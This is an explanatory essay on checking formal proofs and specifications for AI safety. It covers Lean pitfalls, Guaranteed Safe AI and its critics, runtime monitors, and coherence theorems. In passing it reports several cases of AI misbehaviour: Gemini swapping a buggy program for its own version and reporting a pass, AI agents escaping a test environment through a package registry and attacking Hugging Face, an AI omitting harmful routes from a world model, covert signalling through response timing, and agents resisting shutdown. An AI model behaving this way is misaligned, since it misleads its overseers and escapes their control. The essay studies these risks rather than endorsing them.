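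Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook. It takes an equation in whole numbers that contains a number n, and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial if N exists. But suppose the equation is x + y = n. It has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so N doesn't exist and r isn't a number. An obvious translation into Lean compiles anyway, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, and Lean proves the identity for that value.

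Bastounis and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot translate such textbooks faithfully unless it knows whether N exists. They prove that no program can always work this out if the equation may have nine or more unknowns besides n, even with a device that solves the halting problem. They then construct harder and harder versions of the example, without limit.

This is a real theorem, but it has little bearing on ordinary translation. It applies to a system that must always either translate faithfully or declare that no faithful translation is possible. It doesn't apply to a system that can answer "I don't know", and no human translator meets the stricter standard either. The theorem is also about settling a mathematical question hidden in the text, whereas a translator can put "the present King of France is bald" into German without knowing whether France has a king.

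Similarly, an AI system could write "if N exists, then" in front of the remark. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that Jana and colleagues' third property forbids this, because the textbook doesn't contain that condition. But a reviewer can see an added condition and object to it, whereas the default value of 0 is hidden in a library function. Neither of the Navier-Stokes mismatches involves undecidable questions. The theorem rules out a perfect automatic translator for all of mathematics, but people can still check a particular specification.

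### What OpenAI proved about Yang-Mills theory

The Yang-Mills dispute is about the theorem itself, whereas the Navier-Stokes dispute was about the written proof. Yang-Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Another Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

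On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced "a mathematically rigorous existence proof" for several theories of this type, including "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles. At first it did not release the proof or the Lean code, but gave five physicists, led by David Gross, access to them. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote that he could not tell from the announcement what "existence" meant. He first guessed that the proof might cover only a small volume of space.

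The five physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponds to the existence part of the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They relied on the kernel to check the proof and on their own knowledge to check the statement. This division of labour is sensible, and they were open about it, but a headline saying that physicists had confirmed the proof would be misleading.

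Woit objected that OpenAI had not proved what the prize problem asks for. Arthur Jaffe, one of the five physicists, wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten. Their description excludes proofs of *weak existence* by compactness unless other arguments establish properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms.

A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations stays within bounds, so some of them must approach a limit. It does not identify the limit or show that there is only one. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on stays between 0 and 1, but its odd-numbered terms have the limit 0 and its even-numbered terms have the limit 1. According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper accompanying the proof acknowledges that it establishes neither a unique limit for infinite volume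 nor a mass gap.

Whether Woit is right depends on what else the proof establishes about the limit. Mint reports that the five physicists judged the existence part of the problem solved, and Witten called the result a "very important milestone". The disagreement is over which theorem the problem requires, so running more checkers won't settle it. An outsider can at least ask the physicists which properties of the limit the Lean theorem includes, and compare their answer with the exception in the official description.

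After criticism of the secrecy, the physicists released all the material in late November. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes their assessment of pure Yang-Mills theory as mainly a check that the Lean code matches the written claims. He calls their assessments of the other theories highly incomplete.

He also points out that OpenAI's "completion of the Standard Model" has no Higgs field. In the Standard Model, this field gives elementary particles their mass, so Woit argues that the theory in the proof has nothing to do with the Standard Model. He had only skimmed the material, and he is not neutral, since he considers the whole announcement a publicity stunt. But another physicist could check whether the theory has a Higgs field without understanding the 1,147-page proof.

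### A budget theorem about nothing

A company that proves its purchasing agent safe has no official problem description to check its theorem against. One of the easiest mistakes is to write a *vacuous* specification, which holds only because its condition can never be met.

Negative prices caused trouble for the original budget theorem, because a refund could hide overspending. Suppose the company therefore decides to assume that all prices are positive, and an AI system writes this:

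```lean
def spent (prices : List Nat) : Nat := prices.sum

theorem within_budget (prices : List Nat)
    (h : ∀ p : Nat, 0 < p) : spent prices ≤ 100 :=
  absurd (h 0) (Nat.lt_irrefl 0)
```

The condition `h` means that every natural number is greater than 0, though it looks like "every price p is positive". It is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and any conclusion follows from a false condition. The proof in the last line uses only the fact that 0 is not greater than 0.

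The theorem proves nothing about the company's guard. The first line defines spending as the sum of all proposed prices, which is what the company would pay if the guard approved everything. Five purchases at 1,000 each would cost 5,000, and the theorem would still hold. The file contains no `sorry` and no suspicious axioms, and every sound kernel would accept it.

One test case exposes the mistake. To apply the theorem to a day with a single purchase at 60, someone must first meet its condition by proving that every natural number is greater than 0. That is impossible whatever the day's purchases are, so the theorem never applies.

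The condition should have been `∀ p ∈ prices, 0 < p`, which means that every price in the list is positive. Purchases at 60 and at 1,000 both meet it, and since 1,000 is more than 100, the corrected theorem is false. Nobody can prove it until the company replaces the first line with a guard that refuses some purchases.

Specialists make this kind of mistake too. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of Lean benchmarks that found vacuous statements as well as wrong translations. An outsider who can't read Lean can still ask the company for an example of an ordinary day's purchases that meet every condition of the theorem, and for an example of a bad guard that makes the proof fail.

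### Ways to test a specification

Deliberately bad programs are useful beyond this example. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person directed AI agents to develop software and a processor in five weeks without reading any of their proofs. Each proof had to come with tests that could fail, to show that it ruled something out. In Philipp's project on verified checkers, AI reviewers look for cases that a draft specification wrongly allows, and each case becomes a permanent test. But such tests catch only the faults that somebody thinks to try. The corrected budget theorem, for example, would pass them even though it ignores the bank's 2% card fee.

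A reviewer can also check whether a specification implies what it should. If 60 of the budget of 100 has been spent, the guard should refuse a purchase at 70 and approve one at 40. The refusal follows from the original theorem that T never exceeds 100, but the approval does not, because a guard that refuses every purchase keeps T at 0 and satisfies the theorem. A manager who knows nothing about Lean could suggest both cases, and the second would show that the specification doesn't require the guard to approve purchases within the budget, which the company also wants.

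Hickey requires the agents to restate each specification in simpler terms and to prove that the original implies the simpler version. The kernel checks that proof, so the restatement can't be stronger than the original, but it can be too weak to be useful. For example, "T never exceeds 1,000" follows from the budget theorem, but it won't reassure a company with a limit of 100. If a theorem is vacuous because its condition is impossible, the restatement may also keep that condition.

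Hickey's log records more than 250 errors that the kernel and the agents' cross-checks caught in two weeks, including some in formal statements. It can't show how many errors in statements went undetected. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim the method would work as well for other people.

Zhang and colleagues try to reduce how much people have to read. In their Lean framework for quantum algorithms, people review the problem statement, the list of permitted operations and the shared definitions. AI agents write the algorithm and the proof that it solves the problem.

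One aim of the framework is to prevent proofs that are correct but unrelated to each other. Suppose the claim is that a quantum circuit of three CNOT gates can do the work of a SWAP gate. An AI agent could prove that some circuit does the work and then "prove" that it uses three gates by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Lean would accept both proofs, although the sum has no connection with the circuit. The framework prevents this by counting the gates in the same circuit that it proves correct.

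In the nine algorithms Zhang and colleagues tested, a reviewer who already trusts the framework has to read less than 1% of the code. A reviewer who doesn't has to read between 1.4% and 11.9%. The largest example, a quantum attack on a widely used encryption standard called P-256, has 309,481 lines of code, of which the reviewer would read about 280 with that trust and about 4,400 without it. Zhang and colleagues point out that these figures measure length, not difficulty. The lower figures are useful only if someone competent has audited the framework.

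In Philipp's system, the software freezes a specification once a person has reviewed it for intent and the AI reviewers have finished, so the agents writing the program can't weaken a requirement they fail to meet. Philipp tested this by planting defects, and he found and fixed six gaps in the tools that enforce the freeze. He admits that "a wrong specification can be frozen". AI reviewers may not catch the mistake, as Meta's textbooks showed, because they can share the translator's misunderstandings.

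Hickey recommends writing the requirements in ordinary prose and setting the criteria for success before anyone writes code. A specification written later may just describe what the program does. Outsiders can also contribute most at this early stage, because the requirements are still in a language they can read.

### How much a person still has to read

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people only need to check the "short, human-readable end" of an argument and can leave the long end to a machine. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long, but its statement fits on one line: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Miranda accepts that checking the translation of a claim into a formal statement takes real understanding, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. But checking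 the translation still takes far less work than checking the proof.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026), a LessWrong post, is less optimistic about software. People want a short, readable statement of what a program does, and the post doubts that this is always possible, however intelligent the AI system is. One of its reasons is that a badly chosen definition can make a proof trivial by accident. Another is that AI systems may swap the program for an easier one. The post reports an experiment in which an early version of Google's Gemini was given a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that it had passed.

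Their third reason is that a theorem's statement grows with the system it describes. A theorem about a nuclear reactor's controller may have to describe the compiler, the chip and how the reactor's temperature changes. Someone then has to review that description, which may be as hard as reviewing the original code.

Miranda's view fits Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians settled the meaning of every word in it long ago, but safety claims usually need new definitions. Even a short statement can require a lot of reading, such as the 4,400 lines behind the P-256 theorem, although those are still only about one line in 70. Test cases and deliberately bad programs can catch trivial proofs and swapped programs. They don't help with the growing statement, because shortening the description to save review time leaves more to trust.

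One Lean user who commented on the post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in the statements are their own. This is a sensible precaution for a safety claim, because an accidental mistake in a statement often makes the proof fail, which draws attention to the mistake. If an AI system changes a statement to make it easier to prove, no failed proof draws attention to the change.

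## From a theorem about a model to a claim about a running system

Even if a company states its budget theorem correctly and every checker accepts the proof, its purchasing agent can still overspend, because the theorem is about a model of the system and the real system may behave differently.

### The condition that links the model to the system

A proof about a model applies to a running system if the system can do nothing that the model leaves out. Let R be the set of everything the running system could do, M the set of everything that can happen in the model, and S the set of everything the specification permits. The proof shows that M lies inside S. If R lies inside M, then R also lies inside S, so the running system meets the specification.

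The model may include things that never happen. Such a model *overapproximates* the system, which is safe but wastes some capacity. For example, the company can assume that its bank's card fee is between 0% and 3%, without knowing the exact fee, and have the guard stop at 97 instead of 100. The purchases then cost at most 97 × 1.03 = 99.91. If the real fee is 2%, the company can never pay more than 98.94, so a little of the budget goes unused. But if the bank raises the fee to 4%, the agent can spend 97 × 1.04 = 100.88. The proof is still valid, but the model now leaves out something the bank does.

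No proof can establish that the model leaves nothing out. The company could prove from the bank's contract that the fee never exceeds 3%, but that would be a theorem about the contract, and someone would still have to check whether the bank keeps to it. Every further proof starts from another description of the world. People have to inspect, measure and test to find out whether a description is accurate, and the answer can change after the proof is finished.

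Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated beforehand. The agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had relied on tests, but a proof would have failed in the same way if its model had treated the registry as sealed.

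### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues defined in 2024, makes this condition part of the definition. A system qualifies only if it comes with three things:

- A world model, which must predict what the AI system's outputs would do to the world. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can ignore everything else.
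- A specification, which must describe the acceptable effects and how much risk of the others society will tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate on this.
- A verifier, which must produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

How much the world model has to contain depends on the claim. Under the original budget theorem, the guard's record T never exceeds 100, whatever the agent, the shops or the bank do. The theorem requires almost no world model because it is only about a number inside the guard. A claim about money leaving the account requires a model of the bank, and a claim that the agent never harms anyone requires a model of people.

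Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived by formal proof from the laws of physics rank higher still. Even those would need data from outside physics. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

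A safety argument can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in 100,000. These probabilities are lower bounds, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. The proof doesn't supply ε, so an outsider can ask the developer where that number came from.

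### Accepting proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

The programme's appeal comes largely from Tegmark and Omohundro's point that checking a proof takes little computation, whoever produced it. They build on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A developer sends a proof along with a program, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to work this way too. In their main example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each run only with a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any of these stages. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs running such systems would be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy inside to verify. Neural networks would discover useful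 methods and write them out as ordinary code with a proof.

These checks protect people only against a bad proof. An AI system that also wrote the world model could leave out the route it planned to use to cause harm, and the checker would still accept the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible", but a proof that something is impossible in a model may not hold in the world.

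Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In the best-known attack of this kind, Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program wrote there, so it doesn't rule out this attack.

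### Objections to the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that a developer who adopts Guaranteed Safe AI hasn't solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because the developer still has to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson made a similar case at greater length in 2024. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the programme's founding paper, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

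Dickson argued that any guarantee will be about a "severely simplified" version of the world, and that even this will require detailed data about the starting conditions. Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't have to predict the exact temperature or use complete starting data. Allowing for any fee up to 3% uses the same idea.

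Ammann's reply shows that a model can be useful without being perfect, but it doesn't show how anyone can know that the limit of 50 degrees is right. The same problem arises in one of her examples, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but she acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the simulation can be from reality.

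Engineers in other fields rely on imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that models can make things much safer. It is weaker evidence for AI, because an AI system, unlike a river, may search for cases that the engineer's model omits.

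Ammann's second line of defence is a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares what the system does with what the model predicted and switches to a cautious backup when they differ. A commenter on her post, probably Hatfield-Dodds, called monitors an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because a monitor tests the assumption that the model matches the system, which the proof can't establish. But if safety depends on the monitor noticing a problem in time, the developer needs evidence that it will, in addition to the proof.

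Dickson also expected any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replied that short periods can be enough if there is a simple backup controller. For instance, an AI system driving a car would only have to keep the car where a basic braking program could still stop it safely. The verifier checks two steps ahead, and the backup takes over before the car reaches a position it couldn't recover from. This works for cars and perhaps for power grids, but a backup controller can't recall a leaked password or a virus that has already left the laboratory.

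Dickson also objects that a buyer can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. In reply, Ammann suggests combining the proof with cryptographic authentication, which can show that the proof belongs to a particular system and that nobody has altered it. She accepts that the buyer must then trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### How the DNA claim narrowed

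Critics can challenge a safety claim by questioning its world model, as in the argument over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that software would produce biological designs only if they were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann defended a smaller claim. She wrote that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that none lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover a bacterium that poisons food without infecting anyone.

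Omohundro retreated further in a comment on Ammann's post, writing that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was fair, given the original wording, but the new claim is far more realistic because the proof no longer covers the biology. If the board lists a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the theorem will still hold.

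### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ammann largely accepts Hatfield-Dodds's point that the inner workings of large AI models are too complicated to verify, and says the programme doesn't try to verify them. She also considers it a poor fit for chatbots, because ordinary conversation is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

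They still disagree about how much would be left unprotected. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks that an AI system restricted to answering questions wouldn't stay restricted, because a user could keep asking it for the next action and feed the answers to a robot. Omohundro replied that an AI could solve any problem for people while accepting only formal problem statements and returning solutions with proofs. That assumes someone can state the problem formally, and the original objection was to that assumption.

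People are the hardest part of the world to model. One reader asked how anyone could produce a safe overapproximation of human psychology when the AI is clever enough to manipulate its users. Ammann's post suggests limiting what the AI can communicate. If a problem has exactly one correct solution, the AI can only give it or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. This limit holds in a model that ignores response time, but another reader pointed out that the AI could also send information through how long it takes to answer.

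People also disagree about whether AI will help soon enough. Dickson accepted that AI is getting better at proofs but thought that modelling and specification were the hard part. He argued that an AI able to do that work would already be dangerous. Ammann expects narrower AI tools to help human experts write models well before such an AI exists. The commenter, probably Hatfield-Dodds, called the whole programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this was unfair because the founding paper was less than a year old.

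### Neural networks and rounding

Some early verification results for small neural networks failed because the software did not properly account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. A typical theorem was that no tiny change to a picture could alter a network's answer. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found pictures for which a verification program had certified such a claim even though it was false.

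Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so they round most real numbers. In a common format with about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 1. If a car's network answers "stop" whenever this result is greater than 0, a proof based on exact arithmetic would show that the car stops, but the car's computer won't stop it. The remedy is again to overapproximate, by having the verifier allow for every rounding error the computer could make.

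Size is now a bigger obstacle than rounding. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro agreed that verifying language models directly is unlikely to be practical, though tools can prove limits on the outputs of simpler networks.

Current work on neural networks that control machines often looks for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For example, if a ball rolling in a bowl always loses height until it reaches the bottom, it must settle there, and nobody has to calculate its path. For a power grid, an AI system would search for a quantity that behaves like the ball's height, and a small trusted program would check that it always falls. The certificate still depends on a model of the grid. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann called this approach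 promising because directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be feasible.

### Where verified systems had bugs

Ordinary software provides better evidence about how running systems differ from the models used in their proofs. Distributed systems keep the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

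| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Shim layer*, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old saved data before writing the new copy, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make IronFleet's tool report an incorrect program as verified |
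| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

Most of the shim-layer bugs come from differences between the model and the running system. Chapar's method assumed a reliable network, but its servers used connections that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old message could overwrite newer data. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code crashed the server when another computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct but ran out of memory, and the proof didn't cover memory limits.

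In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off the protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. In a payment system, such a change could charge a customer twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't require the protection. They added a code comment to clarify this. Most people building on the system would have expected the protection, so they needed to check exactly what the proof covered before relying on it.

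The proofs worked where they applied. Protocols are notoriously difficult to program, and mature systems without proofs had many protocol mistakes, but Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for such mistakes in the verified systems and found none. The 16 bugs they did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and testing aimed at that boundary detected 13 of them. The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes, but the boundary is an obvious first thing for an outsider to ask about.

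*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) refers to these as bugs in the systems' "formal specifications and proofs", which could lead that outsider to look for them in the wrong place. Fonseca and colleagues found only two in specifications and most in code that the proofs didn't cover.

### AI-written proofs and what ARIA funds

Verified software has been rare partly because it took so much expert work. In 2023 Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, still had to ask whether it was practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. AI is changing the cost. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published in November 2025, gave success rates for tasks in which a person writes the specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof:

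| Language | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dafny, a language with a largely automatic proof system | 82% |
| Rust, a widely used programming language | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are a year old, and the large verification projects that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have announced since then suggest that the rates are now higher. A low rate also isn't dangerous in itself, because when the AI fails, the checker rejects its work and the user has no program rather than an unsafe one.

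The figures don't resolve Dickson's or Hatfield-Dodds's objections, because people still wrote the specifications and the tasks didn't test whether a model matched the world. They do strengthen the case for verifying ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds supports such verification, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

The largest test of the wider programme was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million project funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began under Dalrymple in 2024 and ends in 2027. The original plan was to develop specialised AI systems and use them to control physical systems, such as energy networks, under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part and redirected the money to tools for writing and checking models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress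 and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

Ammann, who has since taken over as director, has made cybersecurity the initial focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though existing projects could finish. Building a world model can take a lot of fieldwork. In one of the existing projects, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the medicines industry as part of its work on modelling the supply chain.

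In early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Each team works in eight-week cycles and has to state its assumptions and the kinds of attack it considers. A separate team then attacks the result. This is a good way to test a model, because attackers have no reason to respect its assumptions, but it tests the least disputed part of Guaranteed Safe AI. ARIA attributes its change of focus to the pace of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right about physical systems. It does make the demonstration they asked for less likely to come from this programme.

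### A proof as one item in a safety case

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants expect more than a theorem as evidence of safety. They expect something closer to a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to have the same responsibility to show that their systems are safe, and would accept both tests and proofs as evidence.

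Suppose the company with the purchasing agent claims that the agent will never cost it more than 100. With the guard's limit set at 97, a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's record never exceeds 97 | A formal proof and the checkers' reports | A Lean expert |
| The installed guard is the program in the proof | A digital fingerprint of each, compared | A software engineer |
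| Every payment goes through the guard | Account settings and attempts to pay by other routes | A security tester |
| Fees never exceed 3% | The bank's contract and past statements | An accountant |
| A refund lowers the record only after the money arrives | Refund entries compared with bank statements | An accountant |

The overall claim depends on all five claims, and the proof supports only the first. Suppose the first has a 0.01% chance of being false and each of the others has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 4.01%. A perfect proof would lower that maximum only to 4%, while halving the chance that the claim about fees is false would lower it to 3.51%. Someone who can't read Lean can therefore do more for the company's safety by checking the bank statements than a specialist can by checking the proof again.

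The second claim is easy to overlook when a proof passes between organisations. Ammann writes that a regulator who accepts a company's safety case needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. A software update can break that link, so the company has to compare the fingerprints again after every update, and prove the theorem again if the guard has changed.

The claim about fees can become false even if no one at the company changes the software. The safety case should therefore name the person who reads the bank statements and specify what happens if a fee goes above 3%. For example, the guard could refuse all purchases until someone lowers its limit.

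## Theorems about rational agents and how specialists read them

Nobody can check the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet, so theorists try to work out how any rational agent would have to behave. Most of the theorems they use are correct, but the step from the theorem to a conclusion about AI is usually the weak point. People who know the mathematics often rely on intuition for that step, and outsiders accept it because the argument starts from a theorem.

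### The theorem and the claim about exploitation

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single scale of value can describe an agent's choices. Their theorem is about *lotteries*, such as a 50% chance of winning 10 and a 50% chance of winning nothing. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
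- *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same third lottery into X and Y, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a *utility function* can assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. Such an agent *maximises expected utility*.

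Writers on AI safety have long drawn from this and similar theorems the stronger claim that others can exploit any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. The usual example is an agent with intransitive preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a penny for each swap from C to B, B to A and A back to C. It then has C again and is three pennies poorer. Its strategy is *dominated*, meaning another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

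If the claim held for every agent, a very capable AI system would have to maximise expected utility, because it would presumably avoid dominated strategies. Many people infer from this that it would pursue long-term goals, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

Stephen Omohundro, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, seems to have been the first to make the claim, in 2007. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up the theorems people cite for the claim and argued that none of them establishes it.

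| Theorem | Conclusion | Why it falls short of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms amount to maximising expected utility | It isn't about exploitation |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar, from other axioms | They aren't about exploitation either |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can sell certain losses to an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
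| Cox | Beliefs that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It restricts only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness, which is part of the claim to be proved. According to Thornley, Omohundro's original argument overlooked completeness.

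### A purchasing agent that can't compare everything

Suppose the company tells its purchasing agent to keep both prices and carbon emissions low, but doesn't say how much it would pay to cut emissions. The agent therefore prefers one offer to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. It has three offers for the same desk:

| Offer | Price | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
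| A | 50 | 20 kg |
| A⁻ | 51 | 20 kg |
| B | 60 | 10 kg |

The agent prefers A to A⁻, but it has no preference between A and B, or between A⁻ and B. This is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued A and B equally, raising A's price by 1 would make it prefer B, and it doesn't. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to assign the same number to A, B and A⁻, even though the agent prefers A to A⁻.

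A salesman could try to exploit this by offering to swap A for B, and then B for A⁻. The agent has no objection to either swap, so it might end up paying 51 for a desk it could have had for 50. But its preferences don't require it to accept both. Thornley suggests that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. An agent that follows this rule and has given up A will refuse A⁻ and keep B. It is no worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A⁻ to B.

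The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent can look ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It would act against its preferences if the rule excluded Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, so both remaining options are worse than X, and an agent that knew which offers were coming would have kept X. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility, provided it can look ahead.

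In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published arguments that an agent can lose out by breaking any one of the four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

### How defenders of the theorems replied

Some critics objected mainly to Thornley's definition of "coherence theorem". They use the term for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in some way. Many such theorems exist, and one critic compared Thornley to someone who denies that there are theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley accepts that theorems exist under this looser definition but argues that they don't show that a capable AI system must maximise expected utility.

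Another critic tried to justify the missing axiom with an argument about trading. If an agent has no preference between two things, the critic would swap them in whichever direction completes a cycle of trades that leaves the agent worse off, assuming the agent wouldn't object. But the purchasing agent would object, because its rule forbids the last swap.

A better reply is that the agent may come to behave as though its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped A for B, it refuses to swap B for A⁻, just as it would if it valued B more highly, and over time its past choices settle more and more comparisons. This is a good reason to doubt that incomplete preferences would make much difference in the long run. But the preferences the agent appears to have depend on the order in which it meets the options, so people who control that order could influence the result. This matters in practice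 to Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to design agents that don't resist shutdown.

Other researchers thought he had attacked a weak version of the argument. In their view, the case for expected utility rests on a whole body of theory, not on any single theorem. That may well explain why specialists believe the conclusion, but it is a different kind of support from a proof. Someone who had read only that "coherence theorems" imply the conclusion could not have known that the support was of this kind.

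Even an agent that maximises expected utility need not pursue anything recognisable as a goal, a point Rohin Shah made several years before Thornley. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it performs and 0 to everything else. Predicting that an AI system will gather resources therefore requires an assumption about what kind of utility function it has, which the theorems don't provide.

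Thornley's post and Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known defence of the theorems both have 158 points on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page, which collects posts on the subject, so counting votes won't settle the dispute. The page also lists a "toy" coherence theorem that John Wentworth and David Lorell published in 2024. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether training would push capable systems towards complete preferences, which depends on how developers train them.

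### Natural abstractions and their missing proofs

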